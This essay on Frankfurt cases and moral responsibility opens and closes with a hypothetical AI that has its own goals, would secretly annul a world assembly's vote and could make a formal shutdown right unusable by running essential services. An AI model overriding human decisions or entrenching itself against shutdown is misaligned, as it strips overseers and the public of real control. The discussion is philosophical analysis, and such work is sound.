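# Unexercised AI control over human choices, and the Frankfurt cases

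## The question of an override that is never used

The holder of a *standby override* can replace a person's or group's choices and would replace any it disliked, but has not yet done so. Philosophers have argued about imaginary powers of this kind since the 1960s, mostly to find out what moral responsibility requires. Artificial intelligence raises a political version of the problem. People might go on making every decision themselves while an AI stood ready to reverse any it disliked, and the AI might never need to act. It is unclear whether those people would still control what happened to them.

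Suppose a world assembly debates whether to open a large reserve of northern forest to mining and farming or keep it wild. A clear majority votes to keep it wild, the assembly passes a law, and the forest stays as it was. An AI has followed the debate. It has its own goals for the forest, which also favour leaving it wild, and it has enough machinery and money to get its way. If the delegates had voted to open the reserve, the AI would have annulled the vote and kept the miners and farmers out. Because they voted the way it preferred, it did nothing. In the simplest version of the story, no delegate knows any of this.

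Philosophers of free will call something in the AI's position a *counterfactual intervener*, meaning someone or something that would have made a person choose or act in a certain way but did nothing because the person did so unprompted. The phrase appears in Fischer's *Responsibility and Control* (1982), where the intervener is a surgeon whose computer monitors a voter's brain. The surgeon would have changed the voter's decision, whereas the assembly's AI would have let the delegates decide as they liked and then changed the result. This difference has some effect on what the delegates can be held responsible for.

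### Four questions in one

The question "Did people control the outcome?" combines at least four separate questions: whether the vote caused the outcome, whether the voters are responsible for it, whether they were free, and whether they had power over it.

One way to identify a cause is to trace events forward. The delegates argued and voted, the law followed, and the diggers stayed away. Fischer calls such a chain the *actual sequence*, meaning the events that in fact led to a choice or outcome, leaving out what would have happened otherwise. The AI may have been watching all along, but its watching changed nothing and its plan for a different vote was never used, so the vote appears to be the cause. A second test is whether the outcome would have been different had the vote gone the other way. The reserve would still have stayed wild, so by that test the vote made no difference. The two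 tests usually agree. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) analyses a similar case, in which a poisoning victim would have died by another method if the poisoner had held back. It treats this as a standard case of *preemption*, in which one cause produces an effect and so keeps a backup cause from producing it. On that reading, the vote caused the outcome even though it made no difference by the second test.

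The *principle of alternative possibilities* is the claim that a person is morally responsible for an act only if they could have done otherwise. It underlies excuses such as "I had no choice". In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, Frankfurt (1969) observed that hardly any philosopher questioned the principle, and then argued that it was false. The principle gives one answer for the assembly's vote and another for the forest's future. The delegates could have voted differently, since the AI would have let them, but they could not have changed what happened to the forest.

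John Locke described a similar split between a decision and its result in 1689, in a story that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) discusses. A man wakes in a locked room beside someone he has longed to see, and gladly stays. He could not have left, but he could have decided to leave and hammered on the door, so it seems fair to hold him responsible for deciding to stay.

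A natural rule is that people are responsible for a consequence only if they could have prevented it. By that rule, a farmer who had hoped to settle in the reserve can blame the delegates for how they voted, but not for the fact that the land is closed to him. The encyclopedia also discusses a case from the philosopher William Rowe that supports the opposite conclusion. A train is heading for a safe stop when you throw a switch and send it down a track where it kills a dog. Unknown to you, a man named Peter was ready to throw the switch if you had not. You could not have saved the dog, but Rowe still holds you responsible for its death. The farmer could use the same argument to blame the delegates for the closure. Whether they are responsible for it depends largely on what counts as the consequence. If it is the general fact that the reserve is wild, that would have been true whatever the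 delegates did. If it is the particular event of this law closing the forest, the delegates seem to have brought it about.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* (2003) warns against conflating freedom with responsibility. Someone can believe that people have free will and still think, for other reasons, that nobody is ever responsible for anything, while someone else can believe that people are responsible but lack free will. The delegates deliberated without interference and voted as they thought right, which is a good part of what people ordinarily mean by acting freely, but they were not free to open the reserve. Republican political theorists would object even to saying that the delegates acted freely. In their view, people are unfree whenever someone has a power to interfere with them that they do not control, even if it is never used. They call this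 *domination*.

That leaves power over the outcome. To have power, in the ordinary sense, over whether the reserve stays wild, the assembly must be able to bring about either result. It could keep the forest wild by voting to, but it could not get the forest opened by voting or by any other means in the story.

A person can therefore consistently hold that the vote caused the outcome, that the delegates voted freely and are responsible for their votes, and that they had no power over what happened to the forest. Small changes to the story produce other combinations. If there were no AI and a lobbyist drugged the delegates to make them vote as he wished, the vote would cause the outcome and make a difference to it, but the delegates would be neither free nor responsible. If there were no AI and the assembly adjourned without a vote because the mining companies had lost interest, the delegates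 would have had full power over the reserve, but no vote of theirs would have caused it to stay wild.

### How overrides differ

How much an unused override matters may depend on details that the assembly story fixes arbitrarily.

One way overrides can differ is in their reach. The AI might be ready to reverse only decisions about this reserve, leaving the assembly to settle taxes, schools and every other forest, or it might be ready to reverse any decision. A driving school's car with dual controls is an everyday example of the wider kind, at least during a lesson. In the version the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Sally steers right and the instructor is happy to let her, but he would have turned the car right himself if she had begun to go anywhere else.

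Sally knows about the second set of controls, but Locke's prisoner doesn't know that the door is locked, so the lock cannot be one of his reasons for staying. People who know about an override can object to it, plan around it or try to get rid of it, but they can also start obeying it.

Sally can get rid of the override by ending the lesson, but the assembly might have a formal right to switch the AI off and be unable to use it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) describes how an organisation could keep the authority to shut a system down but have no acceptable way to run essential services afterwards. The people in charge also need enough information to notice that something is wrong, and enough time to respond. If the AI runs the power grid and the hospitals, a treaty clause permitting a shutdown may not make the override removable in practice.

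The last detail is whose wishes the override follows. Suppose the delegates, fearing their own panic, had instructed the AI to annul any vote to open the reserve within a year of a financial crash. A reversal would then enforce their earlier decision against their later one, and if they could also cancel the instruction, it would be odd to say the AI had taken the decision away from them. In the original story, the AI has goals of its own, and its agreement with the delegates is a coincidence. One intermediate case is an AI that acts on its own guess about what people would want if they thought longer. The guess might be sincere and even accurate, but the delegates have no say in how the AI makes it.

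### Overrides that people obey in advance

The assembly story also assumes that the AI's power had no effect on the vote, which may be false once people know about the power. A delegate who would like to open the reserve may expect the AI to reverse such a vote publicly, and so vote to keep the forest wild, or never propose anything else. An observer would still see the assembly vote and the AI do nothing. But the AI's power is now part of the actual sequence, because it is one of the reasons the delegates voted as they did.

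The political scientists Bachrach and Baratz drew much the same distinction in *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963). In their example, a sentry levels his gun at a man in uniform and orders him to halt. The man halts, but he is a trained soldier who obeys sentries on principle and would have stopped for one with no gun. Bachrach and Baratz conclude that the sentry exerted no power over him. For them, one party has power over another only if the two are in conflict, the second knows what is expected of it, and it gives way for fear of losing something it values more than what it would gain by holding out. By this definition, a secret AI exerts no power over the delegates, however easily it could reverse their decisions. An AI they know about does exert power over a delegate who wants the forest opened but votes against opening it for fear of being publicly overruled.

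This definition concerns power over people and does not change the earlier point about power over the outcome. The assembly could not have opened the forest whether or not the AI frightened anyone.

Two parties can have a record of perfect agreement because one anticipates the other's objections. Bachrach and Baratz take from the political theorist Carl Friedrich a "rule of anticipated reactions", which they illustrate with a president who sends Congress only the bills that a majority will like. Congress passes every one, so someone who counted bills would conclude that the president always gets his way, when in fact he has been trimming his proposals to suit Congress. Constitutional courts can have a similar effect on legislatures. *Pushing boundaries*, a study of German federal laws adopted between 1977 and 2015, builds on earlier research which found that courts influence policy without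 stepping in, because lawmakers expect scrutiny and amend their plans beforehand. But a known override need not produce obedience. The study also cites evidence that lawmakers sometimes refuse to give way and accept the risk of censure.

A person can know of an override and do what it would require without acting because of it. Frankfurt imagines a man who has decided on an act for his own reasons. Someone then threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. In one version, the threat terrifies him so much that he forgets his reasons and acts from fear alone. In another, he takes the threat seriously and would have given in to it, but he acts because of the decision he had already made. Frankfurt excuses the man who acts from fear and holds the other fully responsible. He admits that it will usually be very hard to tell the two cases apart.

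Professional tennis offers some measurements because a machine gained the power to overrule officials there on a known date. From 2006, players could challenge a line call and have Hawk-Eye, a camera system that reconstructs where the ball landed, settle it on a screen in front of the crowd. In *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024) used the camera records to compare officials' initial calls with and without this kind of review. For balls that landed up to 20 millimetres out, the rate of mistaken "in" calls was 8.6 percentage points higher under review. For balls that landed up to 20 millimetres in, the rate of mistaken "out" calls was 4.1 points lower. Officials seem to have leaned towards calling balls in, probably because a wrong "out" call is more awkward to correct. It has already stopped the rally, so the umpire must decide whether to award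 the point or replay it.

Tournaments did not adopt the system at random, so this was not a clean experiment. When Almog and colleagues looked only at events with matches under both rules, the shift was still sizeable but less precisely measured.

Major League Baseball introduced something similar in 2026. The umpire calls each pitch a ball or a strike, and the batter, pitcher or catcher may have a machine check the call. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*, examined more than four million called pitches since 2015. Players challenged only about four calls a game in 2026, and the machine reversed just over half of the challenged calls. Yet the strike zone that umpires applied moved towards the machine's, further than the trend of earlier seasons would have taken it. The league also redefined the zone that year, so the shift may reflect the new definition,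 the prospect of review, or both.

Neither machine is strictly a standby override, since both overrule people all the time. But nobody invokes them on most calls, and the tennis figures suggest that an official's judgment can shift even on a call that no player challenges. For the assembly, the test would be whether the delegates would have voted the same way without the AI. Almog and colleagues could approach that question in tennis because they had matches from before the machine could overrule anyone. An assembly that had always met under the AI would have no such baseline, and a long run of votes that the AI never reversed would be expected whether the delegates were independent or frightened.

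## Black and Jones: responsibility without an alternative

Fischer notes in *The Frankfurt-Style Cases* (2012) that Locke's man, who gladly stays in a room he does not know is locked, is the prototype of the examples philosophers now name after Harry Frankfurt. But the story does not refute the principle of alternative possibilities, because the man could still have decided to leave.

A better counterexample would have to prevent the person from deciding otherwise. Frankfurt described such a case in 1969, after working through three simpler ones in which the obstacle is a threat.

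### From the threat to Black

In each of the simpler cases, someone threatens a man called Jones with a terrible penalty unless he does what he has already decided to do. Frankfurt holds that whether Jones is responsible depends on what moved him to act.

Suppose Jones is so stubborn that he always does what he has decided, whatever the consequences. He is responsible, but he is not a counterexample to the principle, because if he had decided on something else, he would have done that despite the threat. Frankfurt also considers two other versions of Jones. One panics and acts from fear alone, and Frankfurt excuses him. The other is reasonable and would have given in to the threat, but he acts on his own earlier decision, so Frankfurt holds him responsible.

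The case of the reasonable Jones separates two conditions that usually occur together, having no alternative and acting because of a threat. Frankfurt concludes from this case that coercion excuses a person only when it accounts for what the person did. Most people excuse those who act under coercion, and the lack of an alternative seems a natural explanation. But the reasonable Jones faced the same irresistible threat as the panicking one, so if the lack of an alternative were the excuse, both men would have it.

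Frankfurt expected the objection that, strictly speaking, the reasonable Jones did have an alternative, since he could have defied the threat and taken the penalty. Frankfurt changed the example rather than argue about what "could have done otherwise" means.

In the new version no one threatens Jones, but a man called Black wants him to perform a certain act and would rather stay out of sight. Black waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. He is an excellent judge of such things, and he will do nothing unless he sees that Jones is going to decide on something else. If so, he would make sure that Jones decided on the act and carried it out. Frankfurt leaves the method open. Black might use a threat, a potion, hypnosis or direct interference with Jones's brain. Readers who have a theory of what it takes to deprive someone of alternatives can suppose that Black would do exactly that.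 In a footnote, Frankfurt adds that a programmed machine could replace Black, or even natural forces with no will behind them.

As it happens, Jones decides on the act for reasons of his own, and Black does nothing. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Jones could not have avoided deciding on the act and doing it, because Black would have made him.
2. Black's readiness played no part in bringing the act about. Jones would have done the same thing for the same reasons if Black had not been there.
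3. A circumstance that played no part in bringing an act about makes no difference to whether the person is responsible for it.
4. If Black had not been there, Jones would have been responsible.
5. So Jones is responsible even though he could not have done otherwise, and the principle of alternative possibilities is false.

The argument depends mostly on its third step. Frankfurt supports it by asking why a fact should count in judging Jones when it explains neither what he did nor what he might have done in other circumstances. If Jones knew about Black and offered him as an excuse, he would be disingenuous, because he would know that he had not acted because of Black.

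Stated this broadly, though, the third step seems to make people responsible for too much. In 1982 Fischer discussed an example he owed to the philosopher Carl Ginet. A man wrongly believes he can stop the rain by saying a prayer, and he doesn't bother. His inability to stop the rain has no influence on him, and he would let it fall even if he could stop it. The third step then implies that he is responsible for failing to stop the rain, which is absurd. Fischer answers that the laws of nature were operating the whole time and guaranteed that no prayer would stop the rain. Black, by contrast, never acted on Jones. If that is right, the third step holds for obstacles that never operate, but it doesn't imply that people are responsible for everything they were content to let happen.

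Frankfurt still accepted "I had no choice" as an excuse in some cases. He considered a revised principle, that people are not responsible for what they did if they did it because they could not have done otherwise. He rejected this too, since someone might act partly because they had to and partly because they really wanted to. He settled on the principle that people are not responsible for what they did if they did it *only* because they could not have done otherwise. This excuses the panicking Jones, but not the reasonable Jones or the Jones whom Black was watching.

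The word "only" also matters to the dispute about determinism, the thesis that earlier events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. If determinism is true and means that nobody can ever do otherwise, everybody acts as they do because they could not do otherwise, and the version without "only" would excuse them all. Frankfurt thought his final version still allowed people to be held responsible in such a world.

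### Two kinds of control

A driver who turns right in an ordinary car steers it to the right, and she could have steered it somewhere else. Fischer distinguishes two kinds of control that she has. She has *guidance control* because the turn actually comes about through her own response to reasons. She also has *regulative control*, which includes the power to bring about a different act.

Fischer uses a driving-school car with dual controls to distinguish guidance control from regulative control. Sally has guidance control, since she turns right for her own reasons and the car responds to her steering, but she lacks regulative control, since the instructor would have overruled any other turn. Fischer thinks the principle of alternative possibilities looks so obvious because the two kinds of control nearly always occur together. People notice that responsible agents could have done otherwise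 and assume that this makes them responsible.

The same division applies to Jones. In Fischer's 1982 version, Black is a surgeon whose computer would make Jones vote for Reagan if Jones showed an inclination to vote for Carter. Jones decides on Reagan without any help. The computer affects his regulative control, because it changes what would have happened if he had leaned towards Carter, but it doesn't affect his guidance control, which concerns how he actually came to vote for Reagan.

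Fischer compares Jones with a man whose every desire and decision a neurologist produces directly. Neither man could have decided differently, but only the second is a marionette. Fischer wrote that people in Jones's position can be "in charge without being in control". At the time, he still used "control" to mean the freedom to do otherwise.

This does not prove that people are responsible in a deterministic world. Fischer distinguished two ways to lack an alternative. Something may compel you to act as you do, or nothing may compel you while something stands ready to intervene if you start to do otherwise. Jones's case is the second kind, because Black only waits. Determinism, if it compels at all, compels what you actually do, so someone who thinks it destroys responsibility can accept everything that has been said about Jones. In 2012 Fischer asked readers to conclude from the example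 only that if Jones is not responsible, his lack of alternatives is not the reason. Similarly, Frankfurt's argument supports the responsibility of people whom an override leaves alone, but not of people who give way to one because they fear it.

### Responsibility is not power

Frankfurt writes of Jones, "What action he performs is not up to him." The only thing up to Jones, in a way, is whether he performs it on his own or because Black steps in.

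Frankfurt's argument starts from the premise that Black's readiness to intervene leaves Jones unable to do otherwise. If Jones could still have done something else, he would not be a counterexample to the principle. The case is therefore not evidence that an override leaves people's power intact as long as nobody triggers it. Using the case to show that people remain responsible under an override means accepting that they lack the power to do otherwise.

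The world assembly shows that responsibility for an outcome and the power to change it are separate questions. The delegates could have voted differently, so holding them responsible for their votes doesn't require Frankfurt's argument. The argument would help only in holding them responsible for the forest staying wild, and extending it from an act to the act's consequences raises a further problem about who caused what. Even if the extension succeeds and the delegates deserve credit for the wild forest, they would still have had no way to get it opened.

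The claim that people lose nothing important under an unused override needs a separate argument that guidance control is the only kind worth wanting. Fischer comes close to this when he says that the value of responsibility lies in a kind of self-expression, in making a statement and not in making a difference. That is an attractive account of why Jones's vote is his own, and self-expression may be most of what a single voter in a national election can hope for. The account is less convincing for an assembly deciding about land, because the farmer who wanted to settle in the reserve wanted the delegates to be able to open it.

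### Flickers of freedom

Many philosophers think the first step of the argument is false, and that Jones had an alternative after all. Black has to learn somehow which way Jones is leaning. In Fischer's later version, Jones's left eyebrow goes up shortly before he decides to vote for the Democrat, and his right eyebrow goes up before he decides to vote for the Republican. Black wants a Democratic vote, sees the left eyebrow rise and relaxes. But the right eyebrow could have risen. Fischer calls a leftover possibility of this kind a "flicker of freedom", and defenders of the principle have tried to show that it is enough to save them. (Whether any sign could be so reliable without already settling what Jones will decide is a separate difficulty.)

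Peter van Inwagen developed a more elaborate objection, which Fischer answered in 1982. It depends on exactly what Jones is responsible for. It could be the particular event of his voting for Reagan. Van Inwagen held that an event with different causes would have been a different event, so a vote produced by Black's computer would not have been *this* vote. Jones could therefore have avoided this vote, and he is responsible for it. It could instead be the general fact that he votes for Reagan somehow. He could not have avoided that, and van Inwagen says he is not responsible for it. Or it could be the fact that he votes for Reagan *on his own*, which he could also have avoided. Van Inwagen concludes that on every reading Jones is responsible only for things he could have avoided, so the case does not refute the principle.

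Fischer doubted the premise about events. If the Japanese emperor had ordered the attack on Pearl Harbor in different words, it would arguably still have been the same attack. But in his main reply he grants the premise and argues that the alternative gives Jones no control. People think alternatives matter because they give a person control, which requires being able to bring about something different intentionally. If Jones had leaned towards Carter, he would not have been trying to make the computer intervene, and his own reasoning would not have determined the vote that followed. The other outcome was therefore possible, but Jones could not choose it. Fischer later required that alternatives be "robust", which at a minimum means that they involve voluntary behaviour, so an involuntary sign such as a twitch of the eyebrow is not enough.

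This seems a good answer to the eyebrow example. It is less decisive against the idea that Jones is responsible for having voted that way on his own. A defender can say that when we blame someone for a bad decision, we blame them for making it without being forced. Jones knew nothing of the computer, so he could not have aimed to avoid voting on his own. But he could have thought harder and leaned the other way, and people can think harder on purpose.

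Fischer admits that nobody has produced an example in which the person is uncontroversially responsible and has no alternative. The more a philosopher does to remove the last alternative, the more the example seems to assume determinism, which is part of what is in dispute. He calls this a "dialectical stalemate", but suggests that if Jones seems responsible when his only alternative is a twitch, it is reasonable to think that the twitch contributes nothing to his responsibility and that he would be just as responsible without it. He does not claim that the examples force anyone to accept this. By 2012 philosophers were weary enough of the debate that, according to Fischer, some journals had stopped taking papers on it.

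The assembly's delegates had far more than a flicker of freedom. A vote to open the reserve would have left the forest closed, but it would have been deliberate, so it passes Fischer's test for a robust alternative.

### What people say about such cases

Both sides in this debate appeal to what seems obvious about Jones, and psychologists have studied whether it seems obvious to non-philosophers. Woolfolk, Doris and Darley (2005), in *Identification, situational constraint, and social cognition*, asked how far people excuse a killer who acts under pressure, and whether it matters if he wanted to kill. In their story, Bill discovers that his friend Frank is having an affair with his wife. Hijackers seize the plane they are all taking home, hand Bill a pistol and order him to shoot Frank. In some versions Bill has already decided to kill Frank and shoots without reluctance, while in others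 he has resolved to forgive him and shoots in horror.

The researchers also varied the pressure on Bill, who faces either three nervous hijackers on a plane that troops have surrounded or eight heavily armed ones who will kill him, Frank and ten other passengers if he refuses. In other versions, the hijackers inject him with a drug that moves his arm while he looks on. In the first experiment, 72 students at the University of California, Santa Cruz, each read one version without the drug. In the second, 48 students each read one of six versions, including two with the drug. They rated on a seven-point scale how much they agreed that Bill was responsible for Frank's death. In the third, 48 Princeton students rated how free Bill was to do otherwise at each level of pressure, and also judged a version in which Bill buys a gun and kills Frank with no hijackers involved.

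| Pressure on Bill | Responsibility, if he wanted to kill | Responsibility, if he did not | Freedom to do otherwise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three hijackers, troops outside | 5.49 | 4.38 | 5.21 |
| Eight hijackers | 4.81 | 3.11 | 3.08 |
| Drug | 3.25 | 2.25 | 1.98 |

With no hijackers, the ratings were 6.44 for responsibility and 6.63 for freedom. Pressure lowered the students' ratings of responsibility, and Bill's wish to kill raised them at every level of pressure. Woolfolk and colleagues took this as evidence that ordinary people do not treat the lack of an alternative as a complete excuse.

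The result is weaker than it sounds. Students rated even the drugged Bill who wanted Frank dead below the midpoint of the scale, so on average they leaned towards denying that he was responsible. Only about eight students read each version in the second experiment. Besides limiting Bill's options, the hijackers also gave him a good reason to shoot, since more people would have died if he had refused.

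The hijackers and the drug act on Bill, whereas Black never acts on Jones. Frankfurt's 1969 principle would excuse the drugged Bill whatever he wanted, because the drug alone makes him shoot. Woolfolk and colleagues suggest that some students may have been judging Bill's private wish, which he did control, and that may be why students gave the willing Bill an extra point.

*Frankfurt and the folk* (Miller and Feltz, 2011) reports two studies using examples modelled on Frankfurt's. Participants judged people who lacked the relevant alternatives to be responsible, blameworthy and at fault for both their acts and the consequences.

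Hannikainen, Machery and colleagues later adapted the story for a survey in twenty countries and sixteen languages, reported in *For Whom Does Determinism Undermine Moral Responsibility?* (2019). In their version, set in the year 3072, scientists have secretly put a chip in the head of a man called Martin, who is wondering whether to kill a friend who is having an affair with his wife. The scientists will let him make his own decision, but if he decides against killing, they will use the chip to change his mind. He decides to kill, and they do nothing. Of the 2,887 people who read this story, the researchers excluded 362 who said afterwards that the scientists had to interfere. Among the remaining 2,525 people, 82% said that Martin acted freely. On seven-point scales, the average ratings were 5.0 for his control over the killing, 5.9 for blame and 6.0 for how much punishment he deserved.

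Another group read about a murder in a universe where earlier events completely cause everything that happens. Only 47% said that this killer acted freely, and the group gave him average ratings of 3.3 for control and 4.7 for blame. We would expect this gap if people care more about causes that act on a person than about devices that are never used. But the two stories also differed in length and in the killer's motive, and nearly a third of those who read about the deterministic universe failed the comprehension question.

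Judgments about Martin also varied by region. Respondents in Asia rated him lower on freedom, control, blame and punishment than respondents elsewhere did. Their blame ratings were about 0.3 points below those in Europe and 0.9 below those in the Americas.

The survey is good evidence that an idle intervener does not stop most people from blaming someone, but it is weaker evidence about Frankfurt's own example, because Martin could have decided not to kill and the scientists would have changed his mind only afterwards. He therefore had a robust alternative, which makes him more like Locke's man than like Jones. Hannikainen and colleagues also did not test a version of the story without the scientists, so we cannot tell from their figures whether Martin gets exactly as much blame as he would have without them, which is what Frankfurt claimed about Jones.

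They also did not ask whether Martin could have done otherwise, and respondents may have assumed that he could. *Do we have (in)compatibilist intuitions?* (Inarimori, Honma and Miyazono, 2024) reviews research on determinism in which participants often made this kind of assumption. In one study, participants read about a supercomputer that predicts a bank robbery with complete accuracy. Most of those who said that the robber had free will also thought there was some chance that he would not do what the computer had predicted.

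Other work in the same review fits Fischer's view better. Many people hold a murderer responsible even when they read that God's foreknowledge made the murder inevitable. When researchers said explicitly that the killer's mental states had no effect on what he did, most people stopped holding him responsible. People seem willing to hold someone responsible for an inevitable act so long as the person's own thinking produces it, which is roughly what guidance control requires.

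None of this settles whether Jones really is responsible, though Inarimori and colleagues note a common view that philosophers who reject a widespread judgment owe an explanation of why people make it. The surveys are also little help on the question of power when an override goes unused. Woolfolk and colleagues asked whether Bill was free to do otherwise, but the hijackers and the drug were actually acting on him. Hannikainen and colleagues asked how much control Martin had over the killing, and the answers varied more than those about blame or punishment. The wording did not separate guidance from regulative control, so respondents could fairly have given him a seven if they were thinking of his reasons, or a one if they were thinking of the chip.

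## Tax Evasion: how the intervener knows when to act

An intervener that never acts must still find out, in time, that it doesn't need to. Frankfurt dealt with this by making Black an excellent judge of people. But in *Frankfurt cases and the (in)significance of timing*, Hunt and Shabo (2013) point out that even an excellent judge needs evidence. If Jones is going to decide as Black wishes, Black must see some earlier sign of it, and if Jones isn't, Black must see some other sign that he needs to step in.

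Between 1985 and 1996 the philosophers Robert Kane, David Widerker and Carl Ginet turned this into a dilemma, now known as the dilemma defence of the principle of alternative possibilities. Suppose Black decides not to intervene when he sees Jones's left eyebrow go up. The raised eyebrow, or whatever in the brain produces it, either guarantees that Jones will vote for the Democrat or doesn't.

If the raised eyebrow guarantees how Jones will vote, something earlier has already determined the vote. Incompatibilists, who think that determinism removes responsibility, then have no reason to hold Jones responsible, and telling them that he is obviously responsible begs the question. If the eyebrow guarantees nothing, Jones could raise it and still decide to vote for the Republican, and by then Black would have stood down. Jones then had an alternative much more substantial than a twitch.

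*The Kane-Widerker Objection to Frankfurt Examples* (Cain 2014) quotes a version of the objection from Kane that concerns timing. If Black waits to see what Jones chooses, he is too late to change the choice. If he acts beforehand to ensure a particular choice, he is responsible for it and Jones isn't. According to Widerker, Black also can't stop an unwelcome decision halfway, because a decision is a simple mental act with no halfway point.

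People who already believe that responsibility is compatible with determinism can ignore this. But Frankfurt's supporters also wanted to convince incompatibilists, so most of them have tried to design an intervener that could control an undetermined choice.

### A sign that settles the choice

Fischer tried the opposite approach and assumed that the eyebrow determines the vote. He argues that when Black can rely completely on the signs, Black's device takes away Jones's alternatives, but that a device which does nothing is irrelevant to whether Jones is responsible. He concludes only that if Jones isn't responsible, his lack of alternatives is not the reason.

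Widerker and Goetz (2013), in *Fischer against the Dilemma Defense*, reply that the device leaves the important alternative in place. Once the left eyebrow has gone up, the device will stay idle whatever Jones does next, so it can't be what stops him from starting to choose the Republican. If anything stops him, it is the causal link between the eyebrow and the vote. Philosophers have long disputed whether such a link takes away a person's ability to do otherwise, and Fischer had promised not to rely on either answer. Black's certainty that Jones *will not* vote Republican doesn't establish that he *cannot*.

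This seems right, and it applies to any predictor, however good. Widerker and Goetz also doubt that "starting to choose" is an alternative worth having. Nobody would know how to obey an order to start choosing something and then immediately stop, so it is hard to see how anyone could control starting to choose.

### Doing without a sign

Alfred Mele and David Robb proposed in 1998 that Black could do without a sign of what the agent will decide. In their example, Bob is wondering whether to steal Anne's car. Black starts a process in Bob's brain that will make him decide to steal it at a certain moment, unless at that moment he makes the same decision through his own undetermined deliberation. Ginet and Palmer (2010), in *On Mele and Robb's Indeterministic Frankfurt-Style Case*, stress that the two processes run simultaneously and that Black's would produce the decision at the same time Bob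 makes it. Black therefore doesn't need to predict Bob's decision. Bob decides on his own to steal the car, which preempts Black's process.

Bob could not have made any other decision at that moment, so critics cannot argue that he still had a robust alternative. They have instead asked what Black's process is doing when Bob decides. If it is still running, it should also cause the decision, and if it has stopped, it could not have made Bob decide to steal. In ordinary preemption, one cause takes effect before the other, but here Bob's deliberation and Black's process reach the point of decision at the same time. Mele and Robb stipulate that Bob's brain is built so that, when this happens, his own deliberation causes the decision. Widerker and others doubt that a deterministic process could be fully active and still fail to cause it.

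Mele and Robb add that Black's process disables whatever parts of the brain Bob would need for a contrary decision. David Hunt's version relies only on this kind of blockage, with no device waiting to intervene. By a freak coincidence, every neural pathway to another decision is out of order, and Jones happens to take the one that works. In *Black the Libertarian*, Hunt compares this to building the walls of Locke's locked room inside Jones's skull.

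One worry is that a brain with only one working route is determined. Pereboom compares it to an atom that can normally swerve at random but is falling down a tube that fits it too tightly to allow a swerve. He finds it unclear whether the atom's path still counts as undetermined. Hunt admits he isn't sure whether blockage begs the question against incompatibilists.

Blockage may also damage guidance control, the kind of control that Fischer thinks survives an idle intervener. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his account, a responsible person decides using faculties that would have led to a different choice in some situation where the reasons for that choice were stronger. Suppose Bob had heard that Anne's car contains a device that kills thieves. He would still have decided to steal the car, because every other pathway was closed. One could reply that the blockage is not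 part of Bob's own faculties, but the two are hard to separate when both are in his brain.

### Joe's tax return

Derk Pereboom's answer, an example called Tax Evasion, keeps the waiting device but changes what triggers it. *Frankfurtian Reflections* (Moya 2016) reproduces a revised version that has drawn much of the criticism.

Joe is considering claiming a tax deduction for a registration fee he paid when he bought a house. He knows that this is illegal, but also that the tax office is unlikely to notice and that he could pass the claim off as an honest mistake if it did. He has a strong desire to advance his own interests no matter how much it harms others, though he doesn't always act on it. Only moral reasons could keep him from cheating here; he couldn't refrain on a whim. To refrain, he would first have to give those reasons a certain level of attention, which he can do at will. Even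 then, he could still decide either way.

Unknown to Joe, a neuroscientist has put a device in his brain that monitors how attentive he is to moral reasons. If his attention reached the necessary level, the device would stimulate his brain and make him choose to cheat. Joe's attention never reaches that level. He chooses to cheat for his own selfish reasons, and the device does nothing.

The neuroscientist only needs to know that Joe cannot choose to pay without first becoming attentive, and to have a device that reacts when he does. This doesn't require forecasting Joe's choice. Joe could have become attentive at any moment before he decided, so his inattention up to that moment didn't determine that he would cheat. The device would always act in time, though it might well act unnecessarily, since an attentive Joe might have cheated anyway.

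Hunt arrived at the same idea independently. In his example, Revenge, Smith humiliates Jones with a practical joke, and it occurs to Jones to kill him. Jones nurses his grievance on a walk, decides to do it and shoots Smith dead. To decide against it, he would first have had to consider not killing Smith, which he never did. If he had considered it even briefly, a device would have forced him to decide on murder. Hunt calls the step that Jones never took a "buffer" between his actual decision and the alternative, and philosophers now call both stories buffer cases.

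### What Joe could still have done

Joe could have voluntarily paid more attention to his moral reasons, so this alternative passes the minimum test that rules out an involuntary eyebrow twitch. Under Pereboom's stricter test, an alternative can explain why someone is blameworthy only if they could have taken it voluntarily, it would have left them blameless, and they had some awareness of this.

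Moya illustrates the point with John, who tells Jane a malicious lie. John has a sweet in his pocket that, unknown to him, would make him so ill that he would forget about lying. He could have stayed blameless by sucking it, but nobody thinks his failure to do so is what makes him blameworthy for the lie. Similarly, paying attention would have set off the device and spared Joe the blame for a free decision to cheat, but he had no way of knowing that. As far as he knew, he could pay attention and still cheat.

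Pereboom accepts that Joe is to blame for his inattention, and that Joe had a robust alternative to it. But he thinks Joe is also to blame for deciding to cheat, and had no robust alternative to that decision.

Lockie (2014), in *Three Recent Frankfurt Cases*, thinks Joe can be blamed only for his inattention. He relies on the maxim that "ought" implies "can". His example is Jane, who has no duty to cook a soufflé for everyone in the post office within five minutes, because she can't. Likewise, Joe couldn't decide to pay his taxes, so he had no duty to decide that and isn't to blame for failing to. Lockie also argues that a choice produced by the device would have been the neuroscientist's, so Joe could have avoided making the choice at all. Moya finds that description plausible but thinks it doesn't help, because Joe could no more have foreseen this way of avoiding the choice than John could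 have foreseen the effects of the sweet. Moya concedes this even though he agrees with Lockie that the principle of alternative possibilities survives.

The argument from "ought" implies "can" is harder to dismiss, because it doesn't simply assume the principle and Frankfurt once accepted the maxim. But it covers only blame. People who do something praiseworthy are doing what they ought, so the maxim requires only that they could do that. Hunt describes a mother who dies rescuing her newborn from a burning building and never considers doing anything else. We would praise her no less if a device had been ready to make her save the child had she wavered. If Lockie and Hunt are both right, an unused override can excuse people for their bad choices without reducing their credit for good ones.

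Hunt also suggests a test that raises a problem for Pereboom. Jack is a smoker who could quit only by joining a 12-step programme. His friend Mack wants company and is ready to slip him a pill that would make the craving irresistible if he joins. Jack doesn't join and keeps smoking. Hunt allows that Jack's chance to join might help explain why he is responsible, if he would have joined *in order to* quit. Jones in Revenge has no comparable chance. He can't decide to consider sparing Smith in order to spare him, because he would already be considering it. But Joe knows his moral reasons and can attend to them at will, so he might well have thought hard about them in order to resist temptation. Joe looks more like Jack than like Jones, which makes Revenge the safer of the two examples.

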